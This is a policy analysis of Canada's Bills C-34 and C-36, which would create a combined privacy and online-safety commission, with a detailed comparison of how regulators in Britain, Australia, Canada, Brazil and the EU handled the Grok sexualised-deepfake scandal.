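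The research summary comes closest to scrutiny of the model itself. If a company's own tests found that its chatbot encourages dependence, the plan would have to describe the findings, although the public version could leave out confidential technical information. The requirement covers research by or for the operator, so if a start-up licenses its model from a large developer, the plan would not cover the developer's tests. Inspectors could still ask for those tests, because C-34 lets them require documents from anyone with information needed to check compliance. British regulators have no clear power to require such documents from a developer that supplies other firms.

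C-36 adds transparency rules for automated decisions. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, from a simple set of rules to a neural network, so the rules would cover even a lender's basic scoring formula. Personal information also includes inferences about someone, such as a chatbot's guess that a user is depressed. The bill bans most attempts to re-identify people from data that a company has stripped of names, but allows them for testing whether a model built on such data is fair and accurate.

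Neither bill covers advanced AI models as such. Developers would not have to test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before releasing it, or report an incident in which a model broke into another organisation's systems. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, set up in 2024, does research and has no power over companies. This gap is deliberate, since the government preferred targeted laws to general AI regulation in its national AI strategy of June 2026, as DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* explains.

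The government had already tried to pass a general law, Bill C-27, which combined a privacy act and a privacy tribunal with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg 2022, *Bill C-27*, Library of Parliament). The AI act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left that term to be defined in later regulations. The minister responsible for industry would have enforced the AI act with help from an AI and Data Commissioner inside the ministry. C-27 died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

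The new plan would make the regulator more independent than the old bill would have, because no minister would decide cases, but its scope is narrower. The old bill would have covered a hospital's diagnostic software or an airline's safety system if regulations had classed them as high-impact. Under the new bills, the commission could examine such systems mainly for their use of personal data.

### The case for merging

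Taylor Owen, who studies media and technology policy at McGill University, and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault are among those who have seen merit in the single commission. The argument is that one body would apply the laws coherently, give companies one point of contact and have stronger powers than the Privacy Commissioner has now.

The argument that a single regulator would be more coherent is strong for age checks. If C-34 passed without C-36, the commission and the Privacy Commissioner could both investigate the same check and disagree about it. The argument is also good for chatbots, because the same conversation logs are relevant to both safety and privacy.

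Privacy law applies to banks, shops, airlines and telephone companies, most of which will never need an online safety plan. For these businesses, the merger would only mean a change of regulator. Platforms would still also be regulated by the CRTC, which oversees telecoms and broadcasting, and the Commissioner of Competition. Both would keep their powers, and C-36 leaves it to the agencies to agree on how to coordinate.

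The merger would also split work that one office now does. In 2021 the Privacy Commissioner found that Clearview AI, a face search company, had broken PIPEDA. The same office then found that the RCMP had broken the privacy law covering government departments by using Clearview's service. Under C-36, the new commission would investigate the company and the Privacy Commissioner would investigate the police. Such cases will probably become more common as governments buy more of their AI from private suppliers.

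Two cases show the need for stronger powers. In 2019 the Privacy Commissioner found that Facebook had broken the law in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an app harvested users' data for political purposes. Facebook rejected the findings, so the commissioner had to sue, and the Federal Court of Appeal did not rule in the commissioner's favour until 2024. More recently, the office found that X was still breaking privacy law through Grok's deepfakes, but the office could not fine the company.

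Parliament could give binding powers to the existing Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Bill C-27 would have let the Commissioner issue orders and recommend penalties to a tribunal. An Agent of Parliament can hold binding powers. For example, the Information Commissioner, who is also an Agent, has been able to order government departments to release documents since 2019. PIPEDA's weakness is a good argument for C-36's penalties, but it has little bearing on who should impose them.

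### Independence, expertise and timing

Three University of Ottawa law professors, Michael Geist, Teresa Scassa and Florian Martin-Bariteau, have led the academic criticism, warning of a loss of independence and expertise and of the risks of the transition. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, criticizes the loss of independence more bluntly in *Fix Bill C-36*, objecting that the commission would report directly to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whose job includes attracting investment.

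The bills support only part of that claim. By default, C-36 makes the industry minister responsible for the privacy law and C-34 makes the heritage minister responsible for online safety, though the cabinet can choose any minister for either. The commission would send its reports to a minister, but the provisions on complaints and penalties do not let a minister decide a case or order an investigation.

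Ministers would have influence in other ways. Under C-36 the commission must consult the minister when it writes guidance on enforcement, including when to start or drop an investigation. Under C-34 the minister can demand information the commission has collected, including companies' confidential information but not personal data, if it is relevant to making regulations or keeping the law up to date. The cabinet also decides which services the law covers. Some of this is normal, because elected politicians ought to set the scope of a law. The consultation about enforcement guidance is harder to defend, because it gives the minister a say in when to investigate, the decision a regulator most needs to make independently.

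Funding could matter as much as formal independence. C-34 allows the cabinet to charge regulated services for the cost of online safety work, and the commission could spend that income only on its new online safety mandate. The privacy law in C-36 has no such charge, so the older privacy mandate would rely on money voted by Parliament. Unlike Ofcom's separate industry fees, this arrangement would leave privacy work more exposed to budget cuts than online safety work.

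The critics have a good case on expertise. C-34 requires members to be citizens or permanent residents and to work full time, but does not require them to know about privacy, child safety or technology. C-27 would have required some members of its tribunal to have experience in privacy law. The people who know how to investigate companies under Canadian privacy law work for the Privacy Commissioner, and the only transitional provision C-36 lists concerns regulations, not staff. The government could still move staff by other means, but if it delays, it risks losing experienced people, as happened in Australia's financial merger.

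Combining the mandates also exposes privacy enforcement to a partisan dispute over speech, because the Conservatives, the main opposition party, already object to C-34's definition of hateful content.

### Could Canada lose its EU data deal?

The European Commission issues an adequacy decision when it finds that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without special contracts. Canada has had one since December 2001, and the Commission confirmed it in January 2024. Without it, a Canadian firm with European customers would need to add contract clauses covering its data transfers and assess their risks, which would be a serious expense for a start-up but only a nuisance for a bank.

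The European Commission's adequacy decision for Canada covers only organisations subject to PIPEDA. C-36 would repeal PIPEDA's privacy rules, so the Commission would have to review the decision regardless of which regulator enforced the new rules. Under the GDPR, it must consider whether a country has an independent authority with adequate enforcement powers. C-36 would considerably strengthen the regulator's enforcement powers but weaken its independence.

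Cabinet appointment alone should not disqualify the commission, because the GDPR allows EU governments to appoint their own privacy regulators. The critics' warning about ministerial influence is more convincing, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany without proof that any minister had interfered. Consultation on enforcement guidance is much milder than the government oversight in that case, but European officials would surely ask about it, and about whether trade interests could affect a complaint about a European's data.

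Britain is a useful precedent. The 2025 law behind its new Information Commission lets ministers appoint the non-executive members and tells the regulator to consider innovation and competition. The European Commission renewed Britain's adequacy decisions that December, so a country does not have to copy the EU's rules exactly, and an innovation duty is evidently not enough to lose adequacy. Canada's version goes further by adding trade obligations and giving the minister a role in enforcement guidance. Canada would probably keep its adequacy decision, but only after a long negotiation. Removing the minister's role in that guidance would make the decision more secure, and the government would give up little by doing so.

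### The bills in December 2026

The House of Commons began its second-reading debate on C-34 on 21 October. Opposition MPs asked what a platform must do to escape the under-16 account ban, and Marc Miller, the culture minister, replied that the regulator would write the guidelines. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, objected that the bill leaves roughly 50 key decisions to the cabinet and to a commission that does not exist. The bill's text largely supports this objection, since it does not even set the number of users that brings a service under the law. Some delegation is unavoidable because chatbots change so quickly. But C-34 requires only publication and a chance to comment on the commission's regulations, whereas either House of the British Parliament can reject Ofcom's codes.

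According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the House's heritage committee had heard nearly all its witnesses by 5 December, with one day of public testimony remaining. It will turn to amendments in the new year. Miller says he is open to changes. The Liberals have a majority, so the government will decide which amendments pass.

| Who | Proposed change to C-34 |
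|---|---|
| Emily Laidlaw, University of Calgary | Delay the under-16 ban until the commission can review safety plans; make plans cover addictive design and recommendation systems |
| Conservative MPs | Use the stricter criminal-law definition of hate speech |
| OpenMedia | Make the commission more independent, protect users' rights in safety plans and rethink age checks |
| Canadian Bar Association | Protect children's distinct rights |

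Schuler set out OpenMedia's requests to the committee on 24 November in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. The group's campaign page, *Fix Bill C-34*, puts independence first and asks that the commission work alongside the Privacy Commissioner. The Canadian Bar Association made its request in its submission, *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety*.

Laidlaw is concerned that platforms could have to check everyone's age before the commission is ready to grant exemptions. The government could avoid this without an amendment by waiting for the commission to open, because the ban applies only to services that the cabinet names in regulations, and the cabinet chooses when each part of the law takes effect. An amendment would require the government to wait.

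C-36 has moved much more slowly. The Parliament of Canada listed no second-reading activity on the bill in late August, and Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, described it as still waiting for the autumn session on 19 September. It appears not to have reached committee since. The heritage committee is therefore deciding how independent the commission should be while studying C-34, which gives the commission no privacy powers. If MPs think a privacy regulator needs stronger guarantees of independence, they would do better to write them into C-34 now than to add them after the commission has been designed.

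The usual estimate is that the commission would take about 18 months to set up, though both bills leave the start date to the cabinet. If C-34 became law in mid-2027, the commission would open around the end of 2028. Ofcom took longer to open after it was announced, even though it inherited the staff of five working regulators. Geist estimates that the new privacy law will not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit. Until then, the Privacy Commissioner will keep enforcing PIPEDA without the power to fine companies for most violations, and with staff who know that much of the office's work is due to move elsewhere.

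## The Grok image scandal: one incident before many regulators

In late December 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised fake images. Many of these images appeared publicly on X, Musk's social network. Within about seven weeks, authorities in Europe, Australia and the Americas had taken up the case under different laws, which allows a comparison of how quickly each one acted and how far its powers extended.

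### What happened

The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 23 and 24 December, xAI made it easier for X users to edit pictures, including ones other people had posted. X and xAI told the commissioner they learned of the abuse on 28 December and began responding that day. But they did not introduce their main technical blocks until 8 January for the @Grok account, which replies to people in public threads, and 14 January for the rest of Grok.

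Nobody knows exactly how many sexualised images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 showing children. A news report estimated 1.8 million over much the same period. The commissioner took no position on the total.

Complaints gave regulators little sense of the scale. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, far below either worldwide estimate. When eSafety first commented, reports to it about Grok had risen from almost none to "several" in two weeks. Most regulators responded to journalists and child protection charities instead, and would have acted late if they had waited for complaints to accumulate.

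Grok is available in three forms. X provides a chatbot inside its app. xAI runs the @Grok account, whose pictures are immediately public when posted in a public thread. xAI also runs a separate Grok app and website, where pictures stay private unless the user shares them. X and xAI have had the same parent company since March 2025, but they are legally separate, so a regulator with power over one did not necessarily have power over the other.

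### Who acted, and when

The table counts days from 28 December. A finding here means a published conclusion that a company broke the law or that its response was inadequate.

| Authority and law | Days to first action | Days to a finding | Remedy so far | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom: Online Safety Act | 8 (contacted X); 15 (formal case) | None yet | X repaired its age checks for pornography | Open, but narrower |
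| UK privacy regulator: data protection law | 10 (contacted both companies); 37 (formal cases) | None yet | None announced | Open |
| eSafety: Australia's Online Safety Act | 12 (public statement); 23 at most (formal case against xAI) | None yet | None announced | No outcome announced |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada: PIPEDA | 18 (formal cases) | 165 | Audits and quarterly reports; no fine | Unresolved |
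| Brazil's ANPD, consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors: several laws, including data protection | 23 (joint recommendation) | 47 at most (interim) | Order to prevent such images; monthly reports | No final decision announced |
| European Commission: DSA | 29 (formal case) | None yet | None | Open |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission: GDPR | 50 (formal case) | None yet | None announced | Open |
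| French prosecutors: criminal law | 51 at most (search of X's Paris offices) | None yet | None announced | No outcome announced |

In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal case on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

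Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator's page on the case, describes the investigation as it stood on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts without proof of age could sometimes still open age-restricted pornography on X, and X fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children, without deciding whether X had broken them, to concentrate on illegal content. After nine months, the investigation had led to a useful fix, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

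Ofcom aims to publish another update this year. If it believes X broke the rules on illegal content, it must issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply before deciding the case, so a final decision is unlikely before 2027.

Britain's privacy regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had contacted X and xAI by 7 January. On 3 February it announced formal investigations of both companies (ICO, 2026). The regulator is examining whether they used people's data lawfully and built safeguards into Grok's design. The ICO's successor, the Information Commission, has apparently published no finding.

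eSafety made its statement on 9 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued notice raising concerns over use of Grok in X*. It was already investigating X over child abuse material, and that month it opened a second investigation into xAI. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) includes a brief for a Senate hearing that explains why there were two. X and xAI provide different services, and each has its own duty to detect and deter unlawful material.

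Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened cases against X and xAI on 15 January and reported on 11 June that both had broken the law. The commissioner found that they had not obtained valid consent from the people in the pictures, and that a reasonable person would consider such use of personal information inappropriate. The commissioner asked them to suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused but agreed to annual outside audits, regular monitoring and quarterly progress reports.

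In Brazil, ANPD, the consumer secretariat Senacon and federal prosecutors issued a joint recommendation on 20 January. *The Grok case in Brazil*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes ANPD's demand that X immediately stop Grok producing sexualised content. X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. TRT World reported that the authorities' checks found people could still make the images. By mid-February the authorities had ordered X to prevent this or face fines and legal action.

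European authorities were slower to open formal cases. The European Commission started its DSA investigation on 26 January. The law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) explains that the Commission also extended an earlier case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. The Irish privacy regulator opened its inquiry on 16 February, according to its announcement (Data Protection Commission, 2026), though JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images* reports that the regulator had been in contact with X for weeks. Ireland's online safety regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had responded in early January.

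French prosecutors treated the scandal as a criminal matter. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* lists a search of X's Paris offices among the events that preceded the Irish inquiry. In March, Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. No court has tested that suspicion. CNIL appears to have opened no case of its own. X has its European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on privacy.

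### What each law could not reach

| Law and regulator | Covers xAI as well as X? | Covers making an image that nobody shares? | Covers images of adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act: Ofcom | Only for age checks on pornography | No | Yes, once someone shares them |
| UK data protection law: privacy regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australian codes and standards: eSafety | Yes | Yes, for child abuse material | Not as a systemic problem |
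| PIPEDA: Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DSA: European Commission | Probably only Grok's links with X | Uncertain | Yes |
| GDPR: Ireland's Data Protection Commission | The inquiry names only X | Yes, on X | Yes |

Ofcom's powers over the creation of the images were weak. On 3 February, it said that it was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks the company posed, but the only investigation of xAI it was considering concerned age checks for pornography. *X marks the spot*, a comparison of the two British investigations by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that Ofcom could not directly investigate the company that builds the tool. The ICO could, because making a fake picture of a real person uses that person's data.

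X and xAI contested this reading of privacy law in Canada. They argued that users decide what to create, that the use is personal or artistic, and that users are therefore responsible for consent. The commissioner answered that the companies had built and hosted the tool, collected the pictures and made money from the service. A fake image still counts as personal information about the person it appears to show. This reasoning lets privacy law reach the developer without any statute on AI, but it would not cover images of people who do not exist.

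Australia's law has the opposite gap from Britain's. eSafety could pursue xAI over child abuse material whether or not anyone posted it, but according to its brief, the codes and standards cannot address systemic image abuse of adults. An adult victim can still ask eSafety to have a particular image removed. In the second half of 2025, eSafety sent platforms 567 informal notifications about image-based abuse of all kinds, and 75% led to removal. Removal helps individual victims, but it does not change the tool that made the images.

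eSafety also cannot ban a service itself. It can ask the Federal Court to do so if a company breaches a penalty provision twice and its service poses a significant risk to the community. Which rules apply to X has been a dispute in its own right. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026) reports a ruling that one platform can't be in two categories of service at once, so only one set of rules applies to it. The ruling probably does not affect the case against xAI, which provides a separate service.

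Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports in the EU mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave built-in AI tools out of their risk reports. It would still be doubtful whether the DSA covers the standalone Grok app.

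The separation between the companies caused trouble in Brazil too. Dias (2026) reported in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* that X told the authorities that xAI, X Corp. and X's Brazilian subsidiary were separate entities, and that @Grok should be treated like any other user. The authorities' order nonetheless covered every version of Grok. If X challenges it, a court may have to decide whether an order to X can bind xAI.

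### Where regulators overlapped, and where they helped each other

In the first full week of January, Ofcom and the ICO each urgently asked xAI to explain largely the same safeguards. Ofcom's case against X also covers whether X had regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law, which is close to what the ICO is examining. X therefore has to explain similar decisions to both regulators, either of which could fine it.

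Cooperation helped to close the gap between Ofcom's and the ICO's powers. They announced their next steps on the same day, and each explained what the other was doing. The ICO says that they coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Their overlapping remits allowed an investigation of xAI that Ofcom could not have run, but the two regulators have not yet produced a joint account of what went wrong.

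The Brazilian authorities went further by writing to X together. In their January recommendation, published on gov.br, they said that the complaints each had received were largely consistent with press reports of the same conduct. In February they divided the follow-up, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office and National Consumer Secretariat*. ANPD and Senacon gave X five business days to provide evidence that its fixes worked, while the prosecutors took monthly reports on removals and account suspensions. The three bodies coordinated their demands but kept their separate powers.

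To prevent duplicate enforcement of the DSA, EU law removes national regulators' power to enforce suspected breaches once the Commission opens a case on them. Coimisiún na Meán therefore works with the Commission instead of running its own investigation. No such rule connects the DSA with the GDPR, and Irish Legal News' *New DPC investigation into Grok deepfake scandal* notes that the privacy inquiry is separate. Both investigations concern the same images and the same company.

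The duplication is much larger across borders, because every authority needed X or xAI to explain their safeguards. The ICO and eSafety both said they were working with regulators abroad. The Canadian report is the most useful result so far, since it sets out the companies' arguments and the defects in their internal assessments for other regulators to read. X had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model but did not add the current one until March 2026. xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised fakes a "low" risk.

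### Why Grok is a limited test

When the scandal broke, none of the authorities in the table could use more than one of the three mandates. ANPD was still only a privacy regulator in January, because Brazil's children's online safety law did not take effect until March. The European Commission could not penalise developers of AI models until August. The scandal therefore provides no direct evidence of how a combined regulator handles an emergency. It can show where separate regulators lost time or lacked power, and whether merging them would have saved that time or provided that power.

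The case also does not test the hardest problem for a combined regulator, which is conflict between its privacy and safety mandates. Privacy and safety officials both wanted X to stop making these pictures. The two mandates do conflict over encryption on Discord and a companion chatbot's memory, so an agency could handle Grok very well and those issues badly.

Most incidents will attract less attention than this one, and their harm will be less clearly illegal. Vergnolle calls child abuse material the type of content whose illegality is least in doubt. Unlike the Grok images, private conversations with a companion chatbot leave no public record.

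X is also an unusual target because it has a very visible owner, a large audience and offices in several countries. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) linked one in six women in the European Parliament to deepfake pornography or to sites that trade on it. It argues that most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, where the DSA's strongest duties do not apply. A regulator that could force changes at X might still be unable to find the owner of such a site.

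The dates also don't prove that any regulator caused X to act. xAI's first main block came three days after Ofcom contacted X and one day after the ICO's public statement, but also after more than a week of worldwide publicity. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, and Malaysia restored access after xAI added safeguards. Any of these pressures could have contributed.

### Would a combined regulator have done better?

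In Britain, a combined regulator might have gained about three weeks. The ICO opened its formal cases 22 days after Ofcom's, and a single body could have opened all of them, against X and xAI, on 12 January. It could hardly have made first contact much sooner, since both regulators acted within ten days. A shared file would probably have saved more time later, when two teams were studying the same safeguards.

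But the merged body would have had the same laws. It could have used privacy law against xAI, as the ICO has, but could not have applied the Online Safety Act to pictures that nobody shared. Parliament and ministers have to close that gap. Wiggin's *Grok controversy*, a law firm's note, reports that they made February's new crime of creating or requesting such images a priority offence under the Act, so platforms have to take proportionate steps against it. December's proposal to regulate standalone AI services would cover the developer. Limited capacity could also have been a problem. In October, Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of its case to finish the rest sooner, and a merged regulator under the same pressure might have set aside the privacy part.

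In Australia the limit clearly came from the statute. eSafety acted on xAI quickly under a single mandate because its standard for AI services already applied. Adding privacy powers might have helped with images of adults, if Australian privacy law can support the reasoning that Canada's commissioner used. But the privacy regulator, the OAIC, already has those powers, so a merger would not create them. The duty of care that Parliament passed in November is more likely to fill the gap, since it covers chatbots and does not depend on finding each image.

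Reorganising the Irish or French regulators would have made little difference, because EU law gave the DSA case to the Commission and the lead on privacy to Ireland. A French agency combining CNIL with Arcom, the online platforms regulator, would have been no better placed to act against X.

The Commission has become a combined regulator since January. A ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December, and the Commission's AI Office can apply it to Grok on X. Without X's agreement, though, the office can't simply reuse evidence from the DSA case. That case has gone eleven months without a result, which is not unusual, as the Commission's previous case against X took two years. The Grok case gives some support to Vergnolle, who questions whether Europe needs new rules like the ban before it has properly enforced the old ones. The DSA already covered X in December 2025, and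 a proper risk assessment might have caught the problem before the images spread.

The Brazilian authorities achieved most of what a merger promises by signing the same letter. They also had prosecutors among them, which a merger would not normally bring, since no government would put its prosecutors inside a data protection agency. Their own checks mattered more than their structure. X said it had acted, but within weeks the authorities showed that the tool still worked. ANPD now enforces the rules on AI and intimate images in the May decrees, and an ANPD document describes its plans to monitor how AI providers and app stores comply.

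Canada's experience is the most awkward for advocates of merging, because a privacy regulator with one mandate reached a finding before anyone except the Brazilian authorities. The finding covered both X and xAI, private as well as public images, and adults as well as children. The commissioner saved time by analysing the two companies together and publishing one report. The office also faced less legal risk because it could only recommend changes. A regulator about to impose a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars would need to prepare for a court case, so one with stronger powers might not be as fast.

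The investigation was also technically limited, because the commissioner relied on written answers from the companies and on public sources. X said that its measures had roughly halved sexual content violations by Grok, but the office could not tell what the starting total was. The new commission could help if it hired engineers who can test such claims, and the existing office could do the same if Parliament gave it the money.

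The office's main weakness was that it could not overcome the refusal. Under Bill C-36, the commission's privacy member could have proposed a binding order to suspend the image tool. BetaKit reported that the bill would also give people a right to have deepfakes of themselves removed from commercial platforms. Both changes would have strengthened the response to Grok, and neither requires a new agency.

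The transfer could interrupt the Grok case. X and xAI promised audits and progress reports to the Privacy Commissioner, who under C-36 would eventually lose authority over companies. Annual audits are due to continue until the companies have solved the problem, which may be after the transfer. Parliament should therefore say who will receive the audits and who can act if they show that Grok is still making the images.
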